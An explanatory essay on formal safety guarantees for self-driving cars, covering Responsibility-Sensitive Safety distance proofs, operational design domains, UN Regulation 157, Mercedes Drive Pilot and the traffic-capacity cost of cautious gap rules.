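# Verifiability and real-world coverage in the design of self-driving cars

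## What a safety guarantee for a self-driving car says

A self-driving car has no human driver and is controlled by an automated driving system (ADS), a combination of hardware and software. Before the car carries passengers, its developers need reasons to believe it is safe. Most of these come from test drives, simulated drives and crash records. For a few parts of driving, developers can also offer formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. A proof covers cases that nobody has tried, but someone must first describe the cases, the property and the system mathematically, which is hard for much of driving.

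Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proved that a car will not run into the vehicle ahead if it keeps a certain gap and brakes in a prescribed way once the gap becomes too short. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, and called their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The theorem does not cover signs or ramps, so a car could keep the required gap to the truck in front and still follow it past a temporary ramp-closure sign into freeway roadworks. Waymo's robotaxis drove past such signs in Phoenix six times in April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the notice that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator. Nothing in the notice connects those events with a proof. They show a limit on what the cars could handle, which is different from an ability given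 up to make a system provable. The two are easy to confuse because most deployed systems have no proof that covers the whole car.

An automated driving system (ADS) does three jobs. Sensing turns data from cameras and other sensors into a description of the surroundings. Planning decides what to do, such as change lanes or overtake another car. Control turns that decision into steering, throttle and brake commands. The distance proof belongs to planning and takes the positions and speeds of the cars as given. Recognizing a ramp-closure sign is first a sensing problem, and nobody has an equation for what such a sign looks like to a camera.

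### The form of a guarantee

Nearly all safety proofs for driving have the same form: for every situation in a set X, if assumptions A hold, then property P holds. The case of one car following another illustrates X, A and P.

X is the set of situations in which two cars drive in the same direction in a single lane and the gap between them exceeds a minimum that depends on their speeds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) requires that the car be able to check this condition instantly, from present values only. Much of the appeal of RSS is that it replaces a question about the future (will these cars collide?) with a question about a distance and two speeds that the car can measure now. With Hasuo's example values, which include a response time of 0.3 seconds, two cars that both travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) need a gap of about 34 metres.

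A contains the assumptions that the car cannot check: the front car brakes no harder than a stated limit and does not reverse, the rear car starts to brake within its response time and has brakes as good as its developers believe, and the measured gap and speeds are right. Hasuo also excludes the case where a comet stops the front car dead, because without an exclusion like this, no finite formula based on the front car's brakes would be safe.

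P means only that the rear car does not collide with the car in front. A vehicle from the next lane may still swerve into the rear car. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), which extends the method to crossings, describes the central idea of RSS as splitting the safety theorem into two parts and putting all the proof effort into the conditional part.

How does a theorem of this kind reach an actual road? Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, give the step in one line. Let m be the mathematical model and x the data and other materials from the design stage; let w be the real machine and e the environment it meets. Ĝ is a guarantee about the model, G is the matching claim about the real machine, and the sign ⊨ means "satisfies". Then

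(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) and (w, e, m, x ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

Without assumptions linking the model to the real car, a safety theorem is still true, but only of the model. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and drones in which software controls a physical process. Of the labels they attached to those assumptions, 53.8 percent concerned modelling and 8.5 percent concerned sensing or perception. Papers often left perception assumptions unstated even where a safety claim depended on them. Part of this gap may come from how the assumptions were counted, because a few papers treat perception as part of a larger model. Leaving perception assumptions out of a driving proof is still a problem, because a distance rule can't keep the car a safe distance away if the sensors report a gap of 50 metres when the true gap is 20.

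The older engineering terms for the two halves of the problem are verification and validation. Verification checks whether developers built a system to its specification (the precise statement of the property to be proved), and validation checks whether the specification was the right one. A proof is a form of verification. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about software in general, divides the problem more finely. A sound proof covers the cases that tests miss, as projects such as the seL4 operating-system kernel have shown for real software, but it doesn't establish whether the requirement matches what people wanted or whether the model matches the world. For example, a car that ignores a closed ramp can still meet its specification if the specification doesn't include ramps.

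The industry's standards separate hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as hardware faults or software bugs. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's specification or performance falls short. Failure to recognise a sign normally falls under ISO 21448.

### Why developers want proofs

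Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving a great deal and counting the crashes cannot deliver the level of safety they have in mind. They put the human fatality rate at about one per million hours of driving and suppose that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means one fatality per billion hours. To support a rate that low, a developer needs something like a billion hours on the road, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Changing even one line of the planning software afterward may introduce a new failure, so the developer has to start the count again.

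Even a billion hours without a fatality cannot reliably distinguish a car with a true rate of one fatality per billion hours from one that never kills anybody. A short lemma in the same paper shows that, if the hours are independent draws, the first car has at least an e⁻² chance, or about 13.5 percent, of completing them without a fatality. The exact probability is close to 37 percent.

Waymo claimed more than 170 million autonomous miles by June 2026, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). That is a little under 0.6 percent of 30 billion miles.

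How much the argument proves depends on the target rate, though, which is stipulated. By the same arithmetic, a developer who only wanted to match the human rate would need about 30 million miles, and Waymo has driven several times that distance. Injuries also give a statistical answer sooner than deaths because they are more common. Road data can therefore provide good evidence about whether a car is safer than human drivers, but they can't establish a rate of one in a billion before the cars are on the road in huge numbers. The point about software changes is also stricter than it needs to be. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) agrees that road tests alone cannot establish acceptable safety, but claims only that software changes "can require renewed evidence", so a developer may still be able to use some of the evidence from earlier miles.

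Simulated miles are easier to accumulate than real ones, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a simulator that correctly predicts the accident rate of one driving policy may still be wrong about the next. Suppose the new policy has a one in a hundred million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash, which is ten times the permitted rate. If the simulator's builders never modelled that confusion, the crash won't appear in simulation. This is a good argument, but it applies in part to proofs as well, because a proof also rests on a model of how other drivers behave, although a careful proof, unlike a simulator, lists its assumptions.

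Proved rules also help investigators after a crash, who can ask which rule a car broke or which assumption another driver broke. A purely statistical safety case may give them nothing comparable to check. Proved rules are also long-lasting. Hasuo calls RSS rules irrevocable and expects them to serve for decades. A theorem about braking still holds when the software changes, although the developer must show again that the new software follows the rule.

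"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars", the paper that introduced RSS, still calls for testing. It proposes proofs for planning, where recorded data are of limited use because other drivers react to what the car does. For sensing, it proposes statistical validation on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded data, with independent sensor systems that back each other up.

### How the wish for a proof shapes a design

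Developers can prove a property only of something they have described, so those who want a proof tend to adjust the design until such a description is possible. They can make these adjustments in three places.

They can make X small. One method is to restrict the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which developers intend the car to drive. Another is to cut driving into scenarios and prove a rule for each: one lane with two cars, a cut-in, a crossing. RSS works in this second way, and Hasuo is frank about the cost. Even a simple scenario takes a non-trivial proof, the number of scenarios is huge, and at any moment that no rule covers, the car has no guarantee at all. (A small operating area is not in itself a sign that a developer was after a proof. Companies also restrict where they drive because of cost, or because they have not tested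 elsewhere.)

Designers can instead weaken P, the property being guaranteed. People want a car that has no accidents, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this cannot be guaranteed for any car in traffic. A car surrounded by other vehicles cannot stop one of them from steering into it, and it could avoid every such position only by "staying in the parking lot". They propose guaranteeing that the car will never cause an accident, and they define cause through five rules, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. This seems a reasonable substitution, since the law requires only reasonable care from human drivers. Other substitutions give up more. No one has managed to state mathematically that a camera network recognises every stop sign. Tools can check that the network gives the same answer when each pixel changes by a tiny amount, because that property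 can be stated mathematically, but a driver would care much more about whether the network recognises stop signs.

A developer can also simplify the component until a tool can analyse it. Full driving software mixes numerical optimisation with learned networks, and Hasuo considers it hard to prove that such software obeys RSS. A popular compromise keeps the complex software and adds a runtime checker, a simpler component that accepts or rejects its proposals while the car drives. The proof then covers the checker and the fallback manoeuvre. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024) warn in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* that the abstractions that make a large system tractable "may oversimplify or overlook critical behaviours". End-to-end systems, in which developers train one network to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control commands, are the hardest to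 handle this way. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, found that most public papers on these systems report empirical safety improvements but offer no formal guarantee.

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a study of camera-based steering, attributes the main limit on what can be proved to the disturbance model, the mathematical description of what can happen to the input, rather than to the solver that does the proving. Faster solvers would therefore help only to a degree, because someone must first describe how a disturbance such as a sudden loss of light changes the image.

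### Failed assumptions and cars that will not move

Even if a developer does all of this competently, the car may be less safe on the road than expected, for example because an assumption fails. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines the physical quantities behind the distance rule and finds few that are reliable. How hard the car in front can brake depends on its tyres, any upgrades its owner has fitted, and the strength of the driver's leg. Most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than 1 g, but some on public roads probably can. The car behind may brake less hard than assumed because of worn or overheated brakes, a puddle, a downhill slope, or a bend that uses up grip it needs for stopping. If the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit, the cars may collide even though the theorem contains no mistake.

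The natural remedy is to assume something worse, but that makes the safety rule less permissive, meaning that a car can drive less freely without breaking it. At a speed that is ordinary on a main road, the example values that gave a 34-metre gap give 59 metres if the car behind must allow for the front car stopping on the spot. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally under such a rule. They also note that a car that changed lanes only when no other driver had to adjust at all would, in most societies, block the road. Koopman and colleagues add that a single worst-case distance would have to suit an icy hill as well as flat dry pavement, and they doubt that people would want to use the resulting car.

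Assumptions also determine coverage, which can mean either the share of real driving situations to which a piece of safety evidence applies or the share that the system handles well. A learned system may handle most temporary signs well even though nothing has been proved about signs. A car can also keep its proved distance from the car ahead while driving into a closed construction zone, in which case the proof applies but the car handles the situation badly. Assuming worse behavior from other drivers widens the proof's coverage, because real drivers violate the assumptions less often, but it also leaves the car fewer permitted maneuvers. In the extreme case, the car stays parked and never runs into the car ahead, however hard that car can brake.

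Somebody has to choose a point between these, because it cannot be derived mathematically. The car behind cannot know exactly what brakes the car in front has, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the braking limits and response times that every driver, human or machine, may assume about the others.

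## Setting the conditions in which the car may drive

The developer has to settle the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car may drive, before anyone chooses a braking limit. This is usually the first decision in which a developer gives up coverage to get better evidence. If the car is restricted to motorways, the developer needs no evidence about how it handles zebra crossings, but the car can't make trips that use other roads, such as a drive to the supermarket.

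### Writing a domain down

A domain can restrict the time of day as well as roads, speeds and weather, and it can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. A developer might require lane markings, for example, and rule out cyclists. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes this definition from SAE J3016, the industry's document on levels of driving automation. The international standard ISO 34503 gives developers a shared vocabulary for describing these conditions, with road type and road geometry among the main attributes. *Testing Between the Test Cases* follows that standard in treating a simulated highway loop and a simulated urban arterial as separate domains, whose results are likely to differ.

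A condition is useful only if someone can tell whether it holds. "Visibility above 200 metres and no standing water" is better than "good weather", which is too vague to check, but the car needs a way to measure visibility and detect standing water.

The attributes multiply. Suppose a developer describes driving with six attributes and allows five values for each:

| Attribute | Five values | Values kept in a narrow domain |
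| --- | --- | --- |
| Road type | motorway, rural main road, urban arterial, residential street, car park | motorway |
| Geometry | straight, gentle bend, sharp bend, junction, roundabout | straight, gentle bend |
| Speed (km/h) | 0–30, 30–60, 60–90, 90–110, 110–130 | 0–30, 30–60 |
| Weather | dry, light rain, heavy rain, fog, snow | dry, light rain |
| Light | day, dusk, low sun, lit night, unlit night | day |
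| Nearest road user | car, lorry, motorcycle, cyclist, pedestrian | car, lorry, motorcycle |

The full table gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the narrow domain gives 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 24. At twenty test runs per combination, the developer needs 312,500 runs for the full table and 480 for the narrow domain.

These figures are rough. They include some combinations that never occur, such as taking a roundabout at 130 km/h, and each of the others counts as one even though it covers a range of conditions. Light rain at 35 km/h, for example, differs from light rain at 55 km/h. The 24 combinations make up 0.15 percent of the table, but their share of actual driving is different. They might cover half the journey of a commuter who sits in a motorway jam every morning.

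### What the lists leave out

Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, listed the factors they had found relevant on autonomous vehicle projects. The US road-safety regulator's list at the time included road type, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints", and Koopman and Fratrik had found that this last category could be extensive. Their own list includes the sideways slope of the road, glare, electromagnetic interference, lanes that change direction at certain hours, temporary traffic rules for a hurricane evacuation, and how up to date the map is. It also includes social customs, such as putting out chairs to reserve a parking space, as people do in some places.

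Koopman and Fratrik treat the domain as one of four axes, along with the objects and events the car meets, the manoeuvres it makes, and the faults it may suffer. In general, a developer has to either show that the car handles each combination of the four or declare that combination out of bounds. Ten manoeuvres and ten fault states would turn the 15,625 combinations above into more than 1.5 million, even before counting objects and events.

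Dismissing a combination of conditions as unlikely is risky. Koopman and Fratrik warn that in a large fleet, unlikely things happen frequently to some vehicle. If one car would meet a rare situation once every ten years, a fleet of 4,000, about the number of robotaxis in Waymo's 2026 recall, would meet it 400 times a year, or more than once a day.

They also expect their list to be incomplete and point out that a car could handle every factor separately and still fail on some combination of them. But they think many vehicles can avoid much of the list by driving only in a limited domain.

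### Leaving the domain

A car may encounter snow even if snow is outside its domain. It must therefore be able to notice that it is leaving its domain and then either hand over to a human or stop safely. Koopman and Fratrik say developers must validate this ability for faults and manoeuvres as well as for weather and roads.

It is hard to validate that the car will detect when it has left its permitted conditions, partly because of what it has to measure. The car has to recognise conditions such as "no roadworks" and "no dense fog" through its sensors, often with a learned component, whereas the gap and speeds in the RSS distance rule are simple quantities. Validation therefore faces the same sensing problem that a narrow domain was meant to reduce. Fog adds a further difficulty because it impairs the camera that is supposed to detect it.

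Testers also have no complete list of the ways a car can leave its domain. They can work through the listed combinations of conditions inside the domain, but they can test the detector only on exits that somebody thought of. If the detector misses an exit, the car keeps driving in conditions where nobody has evidence that it is safe. If it raises a false alarm, the car alerts its driver or stops unnecessarily. Making the detector more sensitive reduces missed exits but increases false alarms.

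Koopman and colleagues met the same difficulty when they proposed splitting a domain into small pieces, for instance by road friction, and proving safety within each. Each proof assumes that the car has picked the right piece, so the remaining uncertainty is the probability that it has picked the wrong one. Having the uncertainty in one place helps, but someone still has to estimate that probability from data.

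### A domain narrow enough to test

UN Regulation No. 157 (R157), on automated lane keeping, is the clearest example of a domain narrowed until regulators could set numerical requirements for it. It took effect on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. An approval authority examines a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it with the system. R157 relies on tests and an audit of the maker's documents rather than formal verification, but it shows how a narrow domain makes evidence of any kind easier to produce.

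R157 originally allowed a car to keep itself in its lane at up to 60 km/h. The road had to be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice, these conditions limited the system to traffic jams on motorways. The driver could stop watching the road but had to stay belted in the seat and able to take over.

Because so much was ruled out, the regulators could set fixed criteria, which remain in the amended version of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). A car approved for 60 km/h must detect what is ahead to a distance of at least 46 metres. At that speed it must stay 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, behind the vehicle in front. It must also avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. Pedestrians are banned from these roads, so the last criterion suggests that the regulators did not trust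 that the car would meet only the conditions set for it.

The cut-in rule is the most precise. Another car, slower than the automated one, moves into its lane and holds its speed. The automated car must avoid a collision if, at the moment the intruder's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking,

TTC > v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

Here v is the difference in speed between the two cars, and TTC is the time to collision, the gap divided by v. A car braking at 6 m/s² closes another v²/12 metres before the speeds match, a distance that would take v/12 seconds to cover at the original closing speed. The rule adds a margin of 0.35 seconds. If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and the intruder 24 km/h, v is 10 m/s and the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or just under 12 metres. The rule applies only if the intruder's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

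Where no such number exists, the car must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". R157 offers two mathematical models of this driver as guidance. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a European Commission publication, explains that the models separate preventable from unpreventable situations in three motorway events: a car cutting in, a car ahead swerving out of the lane to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly. The first model's driver notices a cut-in once the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, and then takes 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the car covers about 19 metres in that time. The second model's driver anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it, using a distance formula with much the same inputs as the RSS gap. If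 the simulated driver crashes, the situation counts as unpreventable and the real car is not obliged to avoid the crash.

Defining "careful" by two simulated drivers lets a computer check it, but does not show that careful people drive like either model. The models also start braking at different moments, so the same cut-in may count as preventable under one and unpreventable under the other.

Since January 2023, R157 has allowed lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h, but this wider domain requires more capable cars. To be approved for more than 60 km/h, a car must be able to change lanes by itself on the way to an emergency stop. At 130 km/h, its sensors must cover at least 150 metres ahead. Braking at 5 m/s² from that speed takes about 130 metres, which leaves roughly half a second to react.

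Some criteria also became less definite. Above 60 km/h, each country's own rules replace the table of following distances. The requirement to avoid the crossing pedestrian becomes a requirement to have "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

R157 also specifies what the car must do when the conditions in which it may drive come to an end. If that point is known in advance, as with the end of the motorway, the car must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop before reaching it. For roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load that falls off a truck, the car must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the problem. It makes the prompt more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the car begins a gentle emergency stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the first prompt.

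Until then the system keeps driving. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, more than twice the distance its sensors must cover. If it detects a fog bank 150 metres ahead and holds its speed, it will enter the fog after about four seconds. R157 allows the car to slow down in the meantime, and a sensible design would do so. Even so, the system has to drive for a while in conditions that its domain excludes, so the maker needs evidence that it can do this safely.

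### What happened to Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is the best-known product of this approach. It is a Level 3 system, meaning the car drives and the human may look away but must take over when asked. In Germany it could eventually run at up to 95 km/h, but the limit in the United States was still 60 km/h, according to a clarification from Mercedes published by Carscoops.

The United States doesn't apply R157, but the American version of Drive Pilot was just as restricted. Mercedes offered it on the S-Class and the electric EQS and, according to WardsAuto, only in California and Nevada. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) announced a software update that made the system available in more situations, including certain construction zones.

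In January 2026 Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had temporarily scrapped Drive Pilot, little more than two years after its American debut. The facelifted S-Class instead gets MB.Drive Assist Pro, which drives in complicated city traffic and changes lanes by itself but needs the driver's constant supervision. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the system's value to customers and American regulation, which required it to certify a Level 3 system state by state. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* lists mounting costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers as reasons for the pause.

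None of these reasons is a safety failure, but two of them, usability and value to customers, seem to result directly from the narrow domain. An owner whose motorway traffic moved at 100 km/h could never have switched on the American version. One who did use it had to take the wheel back when the jam cleared or stay at 60 km/h while other traffic sped up. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the decision came from the narrow domain and how much from paperwork and suppliers, but the company's next plan suggests that the domain mattered. Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the maximum R157 allows. To get there from MB.Drive Assist Pro, it mainly has to add backup systems for steering, braking and power.

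### One city at a time, or everywhere with a supervisor

Mercedes has, for now, replaced a system that drives unsupervised in a small domain with one that needs supervision but covers a large domain. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also relies on supervision to cover a large domain. The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance, which covers supervised systems of this kind, keeps drivers responsible at all times and requires them to monitor the road permanently. A maker can then offer the system on roads where it has little evidence of how the system performs, because the driver is supposed to catch errors such as a missed stop sign. The safety argument therefore depends on whether people keep watching a car that nearly always drives correctly, which no proof about the software can show.

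Robotaxis such as Waymo's have nobody in the driver's seat, so the companies that run them expand city by city. Each new place can have different rules and equipment, such as the blue stop signs and sideways traffic lights that Koopman and Fratrik mention. A robotaxi company can collect evidence about these differences before it carries passengers there, whereas a supervised car may first encounter them with its owner on board.

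A robotaxi company can also enforce its geographic limits without advanced sensing, by refusing trips that end outside the service area and planning no routes that cross its boundary. Limits on weather and roadworks are harder to enforce. The closed ramps that Waymo's cars drove past in Phoenix were inside the service area, and a map drawn the week before would not have shown them as closed. After incidents, companies sometimes narrow the domain again by excluding freeways or certain weather.

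A narrow domain is useful because people can check the claims made about it. A test engineer can set up the R157 cut-in on a track and measure whether the car passes, but can't do the same for "drives safely in Europe". A written domain also helps the people in the car. The *OpenODD Concept Paper*, from the industry standards body ASAM, argues that users need to know a system's real capabilities and limits to avoid misusing it, and that a developer can't establish these before defining the domain.

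A narrow domain, however, makes the car of little use to people, and the car often leaves the domain. Each exit is risky because the car either hands control to somebody who may have been watching a film or stops on a fast road. Under R157, a car that can't change lanes by itself stops in the lane it is in.

How much a developer gains by restricting the conditions in which a car may drive depends on the kind of restriction. The car can hardly exceed a speed limit, or leave a fenced motorway or mapped area, without detecting it, so these restrictions remove a great deal of work at little risk. Fog and roadworks, however, can appear anywhere the car is allowed to drive. To exclude them safely, the developer needs good evidence that the car can recognise them, and getting that evidence takes much of the work needed to let the car drive in them.

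## Choosing a provable rule for safe distance

Even a car restricted to dry motorways in daylight shares them with other drivers, so proving that it drives safely requires a precise definition of safe driving around them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is one such definition. A car that follows it is meant never to cause an accident, though it may still be in one. The RSS theorem about following distance is part of a larger set of rules.

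### Five rules and a definition of fault

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from five rules that a driving instructor would recognise:

1. Do not hit the car in front of you.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Other drivers give you the right of way; you do not take it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, avoid it.

Each rule needs a mathematical counterpart. The first becomes a minimum gap along the lane, and the second a minimum gap across it. Two neighbouring cars must be far enough apart that both could drift towards each other for a response time, then stop drifting, without touching. The formula adds a small margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line.

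A situation counts as dangerous only when the sideways and lengthwise gaps between two cars are both too short, so cars may drive side by side or one behind the other. What a car must do depends on which gap became too short last. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, the drifting car must stop drifting. If they are in the same lane and the rear car gets too close, the rear car must brake.

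For the third rule, the model gives some routes priority over others. A green light gives a car priority, but if the car can see another stuck in the crossing, it must still brake if it has room to. The fourth rule, which covers hidden areas, is harder to make precise. A car that assumed a vehicle might emerge from every hidden spot at the worst possible speed would drive far too defensively, so the model has to limit what the car must expect there. The fifth rule requires an evasive manoeuvre when somebody else has failed to respond properly, unless that would break the car's obligations to a third vehicle.

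A guarantee that a car will never cause an accident doesn't rule out accidents for which the car isn't responsible. In one of the paper's examples, a car approaches a zebra crossing on green while a pedestrian stands at a red light. The car may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits the pedestrian but isn't responsible. A careful human driver might slow down on seeing that the pedestrian was a small child. A developer can make the car do the same, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

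### Calculating the gap

The rule for following another car is the one that people have studied most. The gap between the rear car's front bumper and the front car's rear bumper must be at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The symbols mean the following, where g is the acceleration of free fall, 9.81 m/s²:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
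| --- | --- | --- |
| v_r | speed of the rear car | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| v_f | speed of the front car | 25 m/s |
| ρ | longest time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| a | hardest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 0.3 g = 2.94 m/s² |
| b_r | weakest braking of the rear car after that time | 0.7 g = 6.87 m/s² |
| b_f | hardest braking of the front car | 0.9 g = 8.83 m/s² |

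The formula describes an unlucky case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up. During the response time, the rear car covers 25 × 0.5 + ½ × 2.94 × 0.5² = 12.9 metres and reaches 26.5 m/s. It then needs 26.5² / (2 × 6.87), or about 51 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 25² / (2 × 8.83) = 35.4 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 12.9 + 51.0 − 35.4, or about 28 metres.

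Now put the rear car on ice, where it can brake at only 0.1 g. Its braking distance rises to 357 metres and the required gap to about 335 metres. (This slightly overstates the case, because a car with so little grip could not accelerate at 0.3 g either. Capping its acceleration at 0.1 g brings the gap down to 308 metres.)

Most of those 335 metres come from the difference in how hard the two cars can brake. If the front car is on the same ice and can also brake at only 0.1 g, the formula gives 51 metres. The long gap is necessary only when the car in front has grip that the car behind lacks. Koopman and colleagues describe how this can happen on a single stretch of road in snowy weather, when the front car brakes on a cleared wheel track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

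### Why nobody hits the car in front

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. For up to ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is long enough again or the car stops. If it stops while the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped.

The proof is by induction over time. A parked car has not hit anyone from behind, and the rule allows it to set off only when the gap is long enough, so every drive begins in a safe situation. If the gap never becomes too short, there is no collision, since two cars cannot touch without first being too close. If it does become too short, at that moment it is still as long as d, which is just enough room for the proper response even if the front car brakes at b_f to a standstill. The rear car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops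 without hitting anything, and after stopping it may set off again only when the gap is long enough. Either way it is back in a safe situation, and the same argument applies again.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply the same argument to sideways movement and to every pair of cars on a road with parallel lanes. If every car follows the rules, no two collide, an outcome they call utopia. This won't happen with human drivers on the road, but the argument shows that the rules are consistent with each other.

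To keep its rules consistent, RSS omits a potentially useful rule telling drivers to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. Under that rule, a car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would have to brake and accelerate at once. To resolve the conflict, the software would have to consider all the nearby vehicles together, which takes much more computation and a different kind of proof. RSS leaves the rule out so that the car can check its neighbours one at a time. The loss is fairly small because the fifth rule still allows a car to accelerate to avoid a collision when the driver behind has failed to brake and the road ahead is clear.

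*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) attributes the feasibility of such proofs to how few details the rules include. The rules treat each vehicle as a black box, so the proof needs only positions, speeds and a prescribed response, whatever software produced them. The proof therefore doesn't show whether a given car's software actually makes that response.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked part of the argument with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems in which software controls continuous motion. Their model allows any acceleration within the limits while the gap is safe, so the proof covers every controller that stays within those limits. They then narrowed the model to specific controllers and translated these into Python code in steps that preserve the proof. The code can run in a simulator, where monitors derived from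 the model measure how closely the simulated motion matches the model.

They also proved that the formula is optimal, meaning that any shorter gap allows a collision under the same assumptions. So if 335 metres seems absurd, the problem is the assumed braking limits rather than the formula. These results cover only motion along the lane. For cut-ins and other sideways movement, the guarantee still depends on proofs that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote by hand.

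### What the gap does to traffic

DLR, the German aerospace centre, maintains a traffic simulator called SUMO, and its documentation gives a simple formula for how many cars a lane can carry. Divide 3,600 by the time in seconds between one car's front bumper passing a point and the next car's doing so. For cars 5 metres long that all travel at 25 m/s and keep exactly the RSS gap, with the other example values unchanged, this gives:

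| Rear car's assumed braking | Gap | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 g | 28 m | 1.1 s | 2,690 |
| 0.5 g | 49 m | 2.0 s | 1,670 |
| 0.3 g | 97 m | 3.9 s | 890 |
| 0.1 g | 335 m | 13.4 s | 270 |

On a dry road, the rule requires a shorter gap than the two seconds drivers often learn, which would be 50 metres at this speed. But a modestly more cautious assumption about the rear car's braking, 0.5 g instead of 0.7 g, cuts the lane's capacity by more than a third. Using one value to cover all weather would cut it by about nine tenths.

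Merging needs even more room. A car that joins between two others must have a safe gap in front and leave one behind. At 90 km/h, it needs 61 metres between them: 28 in front, 5 for the car itself and 28 behind. If the cars already in the lane keep gaps of 28 metres, nobody can merge until someone drops back. With the ice settings, the merging car would need 675 metres. RSS does allow some assertiveness at junctions, where a car without priority may pull out as long as the car with priority can stop in time, even if that car has to slow down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this crucial in dense traffic.

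Cut-ins are the opposite problem, because human drivers see a 28-metre gap on a busy motorway as a space to move into. If one moves into the middle of it, the automated car is left with less than 12 metres. Dropping back to 28 metres by driving 1 m/s slower than the traffic takes about 17 seconds, and another driver may take the space before then. A car that tried to keep 335 metres would leave room for nine cars at their dry-road spacing, so it would hardly ever have the full gap. Under the rule, the automated car is not at fault for a reckless cut-in, but its passengers still lose time and the traffic behind also has to slow down.

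In slow traffic the rule is much easier to live with. At 5 m/s, the dry-road values require a gap of 4.5 metres.

Simulations of cautious automated cars show a similar loss. *Investigation of the effect of autonomous vehicles (AV) on the capacity* used SUMO to model every junction with traffic lights in the Düsseldorf area and found that junction capacity fell almost in proportion to the share of defensively driven automated cars. On a stretch of freeway, capacity was lowest with equal numbers of automated and conventional cars. The automated cars did not follow RSS, so the results are better evidence about caution in general than about RSS.

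### Better brakes, bends and hills

Koopman and colleagues examined the distance formula as part of a joint project with Intel, which then owned Mobileye and paid for the research. They confirmed the formula for ordinary cases but found situations where it allows a collision.

The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop. That is enough if the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, because the gap is then shortest either at the start or when both have stopped. If the rear car brakes harder, the formula can miss a collision that happens while they are still braking. For example, if the rear car brakes at 0.7 g behind a loaded truck that can manage only 0.5 g, with the other values as before, the formula gives a minimum gap of 0.2 metres. With a gap of 2 metres, the car would stop 1.8 metres behind the truck by this calculation. But the car keeps accelerating for half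 a second while the truck is already slowing. Two and a half seconds after the truck begins to brake, their calculated positions overlap by 2.9 metres, so they would already have collided.

The remedy is to calculate the closest approach as well. The gap closes by about 1 metre during the response time, after which the car is travelling 3.9 m/s faster than the truck. Because the car brakes 0.2 g harder, it matches the truck's speed after another 2 seconds, during which the gap closes by a further 3.9 metres. The initial gap therefore has to be at least 4.9 metres. Koopman and colleagues use whichever of the two distances is longer.

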